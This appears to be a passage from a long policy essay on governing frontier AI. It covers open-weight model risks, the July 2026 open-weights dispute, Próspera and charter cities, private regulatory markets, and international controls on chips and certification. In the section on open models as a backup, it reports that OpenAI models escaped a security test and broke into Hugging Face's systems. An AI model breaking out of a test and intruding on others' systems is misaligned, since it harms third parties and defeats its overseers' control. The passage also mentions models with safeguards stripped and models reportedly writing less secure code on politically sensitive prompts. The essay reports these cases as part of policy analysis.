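Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, probably because attacking software draws on the same programming skill that Moonshot wanted to improve. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so the cuts may have come too late to affect what K3 had already learned.

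Every copy of the model has the 9.5-point reduction, which a filter on Moonshot's own website could not achieve. But an attacker who wants the lost capability can download DeepSeek's model, which scores 4.7 points higher than K3.1 Pro. One developer's restraint protects the public only until a less careful rival catches up, so a filtering rule would need to cover all the leading developers.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

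A hosting site can take down a banned model, and most casual users would then give up. On Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

Opponents of takedowns argue that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that governments ban pirated films and child abuse images even though some people still obtain them. American law can reach Hugging Face, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers many users would need. He thinks the real gap is offshore hosts and customers, and that only cooperation with other countries, especially China, could close it.

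Cloud companies have more influence over large models than small ones, because few people own enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3. But to block a model, a cloud company would have to recognize it. It could check files against a list of banned ones, but even slight retraining changes the file. It could instead watch for signs of an attack, such as a customer's server probing thousands of strangers' machines, which would work whatever model the customer used.

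Developers can also keep some control over hosts by contract. Kimi K3's license requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Companies that use it only internally don't need one. Moonshot could use such an agreement to require hosts to monitor for misuse, though a criminal with a private copy would ignore the license.

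### Business users and public purchasing

A regulator can reach businesses that use open models but may not know which models they use. In a report dated November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China examined three American companies that had adopted Chinese open models.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points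 out that sales figures would not show how widely American companies use these models, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The chairs compare the trend to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The contracting ban would allow narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have revealed Composer 2's origin from the start.

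Purchasing rules work on companies that want government business. Suppose, with invented figures, that a software company saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese model and earns $10 million in profit from federal contracts. It will give up the model to keep the contracts, but criminals and competitors with no federal contracts will keep using it.

Evidence that companies have become dependent is mixed. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system but could drop most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

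A ban based on nationality makes some sense if the worry is hidden behavior. The chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Such a ban makes little sense as protection against misuse, since it would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model and admit an American model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Washington has so far not imposed a general ban. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a mixture of purchasing bans, technical defenses against distillation and support for American competitors.

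### The dispute of July 2026

A general ban had seemed possible in July, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and 21 other companies and organizations signed Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI first abstained, then joined that weekend.

The letter argues that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. It also argues that competition among developers and cloud companies lowers costs and spreads the benefits, and that customers can keep their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier. The signers concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and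 that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The two dangers he sees are an authoritarian state with stronger AI than the United States and attackers who use a model for hacking or biological weapons. In his view, barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither, because those businesses are not the attackers and a hostile army could train its models in secret.

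Amodei proposed tighter controls on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought China might do so because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

The two texts agree on more than the quarrel suggested. Both reject a ban and support targeted measures against improper copying of closed models. They differ on who gains when everyone has a powerful model. The signers expect outside researchers to find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks attackers may gain more, especially in biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while vaccines and other defenses take years.

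David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The broader charge is regulatory capture, meaning rules written in the name of safety would shield closed-model companies from cheaper rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed-model developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

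Whatever Amodei's motives, chip controls and action on distillation would serve Anthropic's interests by holding back its Chinese competitors, and he concedes that a ban would have protected American AI companies. Testing can also favor large developers. A $5 million test would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. To address this, Amodei proposes exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls that the right structure but says AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

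However, the charge doesn't settle whether testing is worthwhile. Anthropic's own models would face the same tests, and the letter's signers have interests too. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips on which customers run open models. MacCarthy thinks the government left open models out of its safety review partly because of the industry campaign. If he is right, the campaign weakened a safety measure as well as preventing a bad ban.

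### What users have gained from open models

An open model limits what a closed vendor can charge, because a customer can run the open one instead. If F is the monthly cost of running it, N is the number of tokens the customer uses, in millions, and Q is the extra amount per million tokens that the closed model is worth to that customer, the vendor can charge at most

F / N + Q

At the $24 an hour assumed earlier, a server costs about $17,500 a month. A customer that processes 4 billion tokens a month on it pays about $4.40 per million. If the closed model's better answers are worth another $2 per million to the customer, the vendor loses the customer by charging more than about $6.40. A customer with half the volume would pay the vendor up to about $10.80, unless a hosting company let it share a server.

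Customers do switch some of their work. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). This is good evidence that users leave, but weaker evidence that closed vendors have cut prices in response. Low prices may not last. The House chairs say that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state support, and that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate terms.

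The loss of customers alarmed lawmakers in Washington, as Hirschman would have hoped it would alarm the managers of a railway. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September a congressional committee or chamber took up legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. But lawmakers want a cheaper American product, which is a separate matter from safety testing.

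Open weights have also helped outsiders find problems. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so others could study how missing data changes a model's behavior. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But most of the flaws outsiders find this way are in the open models themselves, so the research puts less pressure on closed vendors.

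The case for open models as a backup is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, while the commercial models Hugging Face used to defend itself still had restrictions on the skills its defenders needed. Mishcon de Reya says security testers often meet the same obstacle even with written permission from the system's owner, and that running an open model locally is the only reliable way around it. Lawyers also use local models for privileged documents that can't leave their systems.

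A downloaded copy also protects its user from governments that cut off access. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June could turn to open models such as Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic pointed to the same model when it disputed the export order. China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, but it can't take back the ones Airbnb already runs.

### Harm to people who did not choose the model

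Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House chairs say the attacker used an open-source security testing tool that was developed in China and runs on a DeepSeek model. The banks' customers had no say in whether DeepSeek published its weights and could not protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

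The case shows the limit of discipline by exit, though it doesn't prove that open weights caused the breach, since the attacker might have succeeded with another model. As with Delaware's corporate law, competition serves the parties who get to choose, and here those include attackers, who prefer the model with the fewest safeguards. Competition from forks can therefore make AI cheaper and more useful without making it safer for third parties.

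### Making society harder to attack

If capable models will be widely available anyway, governments can put more effort into protecting the likely targets of attacks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, is the most neglected defense against AI risks and should become central.

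Kapoor and Narayanan argue this more fully in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, saying that restricting models relies on a single barrier, which lasts a few months at most because of open weights. To make it last longer, a government would have to license model releases and restrict what researchers publish, then add further requirements as the technology improved. They cite software that automatically searches for security flaws as an encouraging precedent. It is free to download and has long been better than people at finding some flaws, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders.

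Their proposals include using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outside experts who report flaws. They also suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, a fork or no AI at all, so a developer can't escape them by moving or by publishing weights.

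The potential victim usually has to pay for such investments, however. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that their costs are concentrated and their benefits diffuse, which leads to too little spending. Suppose better security would cost a hospital $1 million a year and prevent $600,000 of its own losses and $900,000 of losses to patients and other hospitals. Society would gain $500,000, but the hospital would lose $400,000 and may not act unless the government contributes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at this kind of sustained work across many agencies, which helps explain why restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

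The two approaches conflict most over biology. Amodei fears that a model could give attackers a lead of years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can already make those harder to get. Even if they are right, the hardest part of a defense may be making it universal, because a dangerous customer turned away by a laboratory that screens its DNA orders can try one that doesn't.

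## Building a separate jurisdiction or a private regulator

An AI developer that dislikes every available regulator can try to get a new one. Since 2009, economists, legal scholars and investors have proposed new cities with their own laws, and private regulators that companies could choose among. Both rely on competition to produce better rules, and both need a government's permission. The fullest test so far is on the Honduran island of Roatán, where a privately run zone has been in conflict since 2022 with the state that authorized it.

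### Charter cities

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A country would set aside largely empty land and write a charter for it, covering matters such as property, taxes and courts. Only people who liked the charter would move in. A richer country would act as guarantor and help run the city's institutions, so that investors would trust promises that a poor country's government might otherwise break.

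Supporters of such cities argue that they let people test rules by choosing whether to live under them. A national reform applies to everyone, including people who opposed it. A government that is unsure whether a new kind of commercial court will work could open one in a new city and see who comes. If nobody does, the rest of the country has lost little. This extends Tiebout's argument about suburbs to places where almost nobody lives yet, and like his argument, it leaves out harm to outsiders.

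Ordinary special economic zones typically offer lower taxes and simpler customs procedures, while national courts and regulators keep most of their authority. Honduras has experimented with such zones since at least 1976. A charter city goes further by also replacing much of the civil and commercial law.

Shenzhen is the standard example of a successful special zone. China opened a special economic zone there in 1980, when the area was mostly farms and fishing villages, and the 2020 census counted more than 17 million people. Officials also tested reforms there. They auctioned land-use rights in 1987, and China amended its constitution the next year to allow such transfers nationally.

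But the government chose Shenzhen partly because it borders Hong Kong, which supplied capital, managers and a port. It also invested heavily in the city, and the rest of China was growing fast too. Jin Wang's *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones* (2013) gives better evidence by comparing Chinese municipalities that received zones at different times. Wang found that zones attracted foreign investment and raised wages more than local prices, but that later zones brought smaller benefits. These zones never had much independence from Beijing, so their success is stronger evidence for experiments that a government wants than for autonomy from that government.

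### How Próspera works

Honduras took up Romer's idea during the political crisis after its 2009 coup. Its Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow special regions, and opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, the Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012. Two months later, Congress removed the four constitutional judges who had accepted the challenges. In 2013 it passed a revised version, which created zones known by the Spanish acronym ZEDE that had no guarantor country. Romer had already left the project, complaining that the government had shut him out of its dealings with a private developer.

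In 2017 the Venezuelan-born financier Erick Brimen and the Guatemalan entrepreneur Gabriel Delgado founded a company to build a zone with its own rules, and Honduras certified the zone, Próspera, that December. The company appoints four of the nine members of the zone's council. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so those four members can block any decision. A committee appointed by the Honduran government was supposed to approve the zone's internal rules.

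Honduran criminal law still applies in Próspera. In civil and commercial matters, a business can adopt the regulations of an approved foreign country, propose its own rules for the zone's approval, or operate under common law, where the main restraint is the threat of a lawsuit. The company that runs the zone planned to profit from land and from fees for what Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) calls "governance-as-a-service". Like a ship registry, it therefore has a reason to please the businesses it regulates. It also has some reason to be careful, because a serious accident would reduce the value of its land.

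This freedom attracted medical ventures. Minicircle, an American start-up, offered a gene therapy that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved. It was intended to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein linked to muscle growth. In 2023 Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own aging, went to Próspera for the injection, which cost about $25,000. Christin Glorioso, a neuroscientist and physician, said there was no evidence that such treatments worked and warned that they could cause cancer or liver failure. Foreign Policy In Focus, which is critical of the zones, also describes a biotech project there called Vitalia.

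Medicine is a favorable case for letting people choose their rules, because most of the risk from such a treatment falls on a patient who has agreed to it. Even so, a customer who feels better after paying for an injection provides little evidence that it works, so other countries learn from a lenient zone only if someone there runs proper trials and publishes the failures. The case for choice is much weaker for a dangerous AI model, because it can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

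### Repeal and the claim against Honduras

Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and won the presidency in late 2021. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law that governed them, but Castro's government could not finish removing them from the constitution. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole system had been unconstitutional from the start.

Each side accuses the other of packing the court. The company says the Supreme Court upheld the zones at least three times before Castro's allies took control of it. Opponents of the zones point to the judges Congress removed in 2012. The court's changing position is therefore weak evidence of what an independent court would have decided.

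The company's claim rests on promises that the law would not change. Under the 2013 law, investors would keep their rights for at least ten years if Congress repealed it. Honduras then signed a treaty with Kuwait that, by the company's account, guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years. Other clauses require Honduras to treat foreign investors as well as it treats those from any other country, and the company argues that these clauses extend the 50-year guarantee to American investors. Próspera maintains in a notice that the repeal cannot lawfully apply to existing zones.

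Honduras Próspera and two affiliates took the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that arbitrates between investors and states, in a *Request for Arbitration* dated December 19, 2022. They originally claimed about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's yearly economic output. The company's general counsel said Honduras could avoid paying by honoring the 50-year guarantee, according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*.

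The company has since reduced its demand to $1.63 billion. In the October 2025 filing, its experts estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal but was worth $63.7 million with it. The company says it would prefer to have its rights restored, and Simson (2026) reported in *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* that it wanted both sides "to put aside their differences". The valuation still depends heavily on the company's own business plan. The company says it had raised just over $166 million.

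Honduras has lost two procedural rulings, neither of which settled whether it owes anything. The tribunal decided that the investors did not have to go through Honduran courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). It later refused to consider Honduras's objections separately from the main case, according to Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

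Honduras itself also tried to exit by taking steps to leave ICSID, Reuters (2024) reported, but the existing case continued. A new president, Nasry Asfura, reversed the withdrawal in March 2026, hoping to attract investment, despite objections from Indigenous and human rights groups, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). Membership was due to resume on August 16, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

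Even after the change of president, the zones "remain legally void", according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026), but Próspera has kept operating. In September it appointed its own civil prosecutor, and the Honduran attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, said this did not comply with national law (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). His office then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo, 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). The National Anti-Corruption Council, a Honduran watchdog, had also called for talks on the zones' future (Sarmiento, 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*).

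### What a host state's consent is worth

Critics see the claim as an attack on democracy. The Intercept (2024) argued that investors were using the World Bank to force Honduras to honor the policies of a corrupt government that voters had voted out. The company replies that in a 2022 poll only 3% of Castro's voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their choice. The poll suggests that the zones did not decide the election, but it is not evidence that Hondurans wanted them.

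A government can withdraw its consent to a zone, but a treaty may make it pay for doing so. If Honduras had expected a 30% chance of losing $1.63 billion, repeal would have had an expected cost of $489 million. Such a cost protects investors from a government that invites them in and then seizes their property, but it also discourages a government from correcting a mistake, even when its voters and courts agree that it made one.

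Such a promise would be especially dangerous for AI rules because the technology changes quickly. A country might create a zone without safety tests for large training runs and guarantee its rules for 50 years. If models trained there could help people make biological weapons five years later, the country would have to either compensate the developers or wait another 45 years to require tests. A zone for AI would need an explicit exception that lets the host tighten safety rules without compensating developers.

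Próspera's investors had a treaty and powerful supporters in Washington but could not get their legal framework back. A charter could not guarantee a frontier developer electricity, American chips or foreign customers. A new zone is therefore a poor way to escape the rules of large states, although it could attract smaller companies whose products face strict rules at home.

### Freedom cities and regulatory waivers

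While campaigning for president in 2023, Donald Trump proposed chartering up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. The Freedom Cities Coalition, an advocacy group with ties to Próspera, has since lobbied for American zones with relief from federal regulation, but Congress has not created any.

Waivers could give companies similar relief without the need to build a new city. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for exemptions from federal regulations that hold back their products. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The White House science office could overrule an agency that refused one. Congress has not passed the bill.

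A 2024 Utah law lets the state sign temporary agreements that relax its rules for companies testing AI products. In January 2026, Utah announced that the health company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. A Texas law that took effect the same month allows similar tests for up to 36 months. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, by contrast, cannot relax the law for participants.

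Utah's arrangement is closer to an experiment than a luxury clinic in Próspera is. If doctors disagree with 10 of the first 250 renewals, the state can compare that 4% error rate with the rate in ordinary practice. The agreement is also temporary, so Utah can tighten the conditions or let it lapse without facing a claim for decades of lost profit.

These waivers do little to weaken rules on frontier models, because the federal government has few such rules to waive. They matter more for AI in medicine, lending and transport, where older laws protect the public. The danger is that a company keeps renewing a temporary exemption without anyone checking the results. A ten-year waiver would outlast several generations of the product it was granted for.

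### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that private regulators compete for clients under government oversight. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. In their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators. Each developer must hire one. The regulators choose their own methods, but the government audits them and can withdraw their licenses.

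Suppose two licensed private regulators can show that a model will not help users build biological weapons. One uses six weeks of manual testing, which costs the developer $20 million. The other invents an automated test that is equally reliable, takes a week and costs $5 million. The developer chooses the second and saves $15 million without putting the public at greater risk. A government agency with a fixed procedure would have had less reason to invent the cheaper test.

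But a regulator can also cut its price by doing a worse job, and a developer may prefer it for exactly that reason. Let g be the yearly profit a private regulator gains by being lenient, a the chance that a government audit exposes it that year, and V the value of its license. It has a financial reason to stay strict only if

aV > g

If a private regulator earns an extra $15 million a year by being lenient and would lose a license worth $60 million if caught, leniency is unprofitable only when the yearly chance of being caught is above 25%. For common accidents, such as collisions between self-driving cars, an auditor can look for leniency by comparing the regulators' results. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so the government would have to repeat some of the safety tests itself. It would then need much of the expertise whose shortage was the reason for using private regulators.

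The problem is worse because there are few frontier developers. If there were five developers and three regulators, a regulator with two clients might lose half its income if one left. The government may also hesitate to revoke a regulator's license if the other two cannot take on the extra work.

### The warning from credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies show how private regulation can go wrong. They assess how likely a bond is to default, and the bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks and pension funds had rules that favored highly rated bonds, so issuers had more reason to seek a high rating than an accurate one. An issuer could ask several agencies for preliminary ratings and hire the one that offered the highest.

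The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Shopping for ratings doesn't explain all of the downgrades, since the agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) better isolates the effect of competition by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, the two established agencies' ratings became more favorable and worse at predicting defaults.

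Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would audit the private regulators against a public goal, a protection that the credit rating system largely lacked. AI regulators would have a harder task, however, because AI catastrophes are far rarer than bond defaults, so bad judgments would take longer to discover.

### How to keep private regulators honest

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to test several remedies on a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors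 became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

This is strong evidence that the choice of auditor matters, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. Whether the method would work for AI is less certain, since techniques for measuring chimney smoke are settled but experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Assigning auditors at random also removes the competition for clients that was supposed to encourage better tests. A government could preserve some of that competition by giving more work to regulators whose test results others can replicate.

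How the government pays regulators matters too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han's *Both Eyes Open* (2023) compares two payment schemes in a mathematical model of a regulatory market. If regulators are paid only for catching unsafe behavior, developers adapt to how closely they are watched, and regulators have little reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. A regulator that prevents violations then gets paid even though it has none to catch. The finding comes only from the model and has not been tested on real companies or under political pressure.

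Who designs the tests also matters. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies can use safety evaluations to steer governments toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not claim that the evaluations are useless, and their examples show more about how companies present evaluations than about whether any law became weaker as a result. But the concern applies directly to private regulators, who would probably hire from the leading developers and start with those developers' methods. If a government accepts the resulting tests because it lacks its own experts, it gives up control over the outcome it meant to set.

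### California's SB 813 and later bills

California considered a version of this idea in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have gained protection in lawsuits over injuries their models caused.

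That protection gave developers a reason to take part, but it also made a lenient certifier more valuable to them. A developer that expected to pay $100 million in damages over a model's lifetime, but only $40 million if the model were certified, would pay up to $60 million for the certificate, even if the test did nothing to make the model safer. Victims would bear the losses that the developer no longer had to cover.

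The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee. California instead passed SB 53, which does not provide for private regulators. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act revived the idea. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, so Congress would not need to offer a shield from lawsuits to make them take part. But each developer would still hire its own assessor, as bond issuers hire their own rating agencies. The experience in Gujarat suggests that assigning assessors to developers, or at least repeating some of the assessors' tests, would make the bill considerably stronger.

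### Rival international bodies

Governments have also begun to build competing international institutions for AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which it presented as a way to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits with poorer countries. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

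Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

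States can join one or more of these projects. A poorer country might support the Chinese organization to get access to technology and the UN framework to get a say in the rules. Developers can sign a declaration such as the Paris Call, but refusing to sign it, like refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, does not release them from any legal duty.

The choice would become a real exit if governments accepted one body's approval in place of another's. Suppose a country required safety tests but accepted a certificate from either Shanghai or Brussels. A developer could then take its model to whichever body had the easier test, as a shipowner can look for a lenient classification society. The country could prevent this by setting its own minimum standard and repeating some of the tests before recognizing either certificate.

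## Closing exits without removing useful competition

A country can make it pointless for AI developers to move abroad to avoid its minimum standard by applying that standard to whatever they sell in its territory. Governments can also stop a developer from leaving, limit its supply of chips or agree on common rules with other states. A single government can adopt some of these remedies alone, while others require many governments to cooperate. None does much about open weights after their release.

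### Attaching duties to sale and use

Market-access rules like the EU's remove the gain from moving a company or its computing elsewhere, and the EU adopted them without needing the consent of any outside government.

Smaller states would like similar power. At a UN summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a buyer country should be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Under the earlier exit condition, C > P, a small country can impose only requirements that cost developers little. A cut-off switch should cost little because companies already block products by region, but a developer is unlikely to run a separate set of safety tests for a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

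A switch would not protect Barbados from an attack launched elsewhere. Mottley also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. The developer could not escape that duty by withdrawing its product. But Barbados would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there, just as European regulators have struggled to collect from Clearview AI.

These duties apply to a fork when someone sells it or builds it into a product, so they do not reach a criminal who runs a private copy.

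### Keeping the developer in the country

A host state can also act alone, as the United States did with its June 2026 export order and China did with Manus. Export rules can cover a model's weights and the chips that run it, while investment rules can stop foreigners from buying the company. Together, these rules can prevent any developer whose technology the state considers important from relocating.

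These controls keep the developer within the state's jurisdiction, but the state still has to write a good safety rule. They also can't prevent a fork unless the state acts before the developer publishes the weights. Because China's proposed export controls exempt published technology, a Chinese developer that could not sell its company to an American buyer might still be able to publish its model's weights for anyone to download.

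### Controlling chips and checking cloud customers

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues suggested licensing data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which a model would need its own license in this example. The reports would help regulators notice a developer that split its training among several data centers.

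A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work toward superintelligence, is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

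Better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing power, so the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and better chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside some organizations. A tight limit on computing power therefore leads to limits on science, which is a serious drawback of closing an exit this way.

Only a few countries need to agree to restrict the supply of advanced chips, because a small number of companies in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate production of the chips and the machines that make them. Checks on cloud customers also need the cooperation of countries that host data centers.

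Chip controls can delay the next open model, but they do little about the forks people already have. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A fork of GLM-5.3, for example, would fit on a cluster well below the treaty's 16-chip limit.

### A club that certifies states

Trager and colleagues also propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies, which they call jurisdictional certification. A state would qualify by adopting agreed minimum rules and showing that it could enforce them. Its own regulator would inspect its developers, which would reduce the risk of developers' secrets leaking through an international inspectorate. A small state without enough experts could ask the organization to do the inspections.

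Members would enforce the rules through trade. They would refuse products that relied on AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling chips to that state. Suppose a Korean carmaker built its voice assistant on a model from an uncertified state. Members could refuse to import the car even if Korea itself was certified.

Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO standards, they can bar its airlines from the United States. Port inspectors check one ship at a time, but this penalty applies to a country's airlines as a group, which gives the country a reason to improve its regulator.

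International agreements often fail because each member hopes another will take on the burden of punishing violators. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that enforce the trade restrictions, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified state could lose its own certificate. They cite research suggesting that treaties enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

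A common rule would also help small markets. In the earlier invented example, a developer gave up a market worth $50 million a year because compliance cost $200 million. If ten such countries accepted the same tests, leaving would cost the developer $500 million a year, so it would comply. But suppose instead that one large member accounted for $350 million of that total. If that member left, the remaining $150 million would not justify the cost of compliance, and the developer would withdraw from all the other members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

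Software is harder to stop at a border than a car. Members could require tests before their own developers publish weights, and could keep products built on an outsider's model out of their markets. But a trade ban hardly affects an outside developer that gives its model away.

### Topping up a missing test

Under the global minimum tax, another country can collect the difference when a tax haven charges too little. A similar rule for AI would let one state apply the safety minimum when another did not. To sell its model, the developer would have to give testers access so they could run the missing tests. A fine equal to the developer's savings would not be enough, because it would remove the financial advantage of skipping the tests but not the danger.

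Suppose the agreed minimum calls for $20 million of tests and the home country requires only $5 million. A country where the developer sells the model could run the other $15 million at the developer's expense. The home country would have the first chance to run them, followed by the country where the training took place and then any country with customers. Every country would have to accept each result, or the developer might pay for the same test thirty times.

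A top-up rule treats careful developers in lenient states more fairly than certifying states does. Certification would shut them out along with their careless neighbors, but a top-up rule would require no extra work from them if they had already done the tests. A top-up rule also doesn't need the lenient state's consent. However, the importing state would need expert testers, whereas a club member can enforce a trade ban with a list of certified states.

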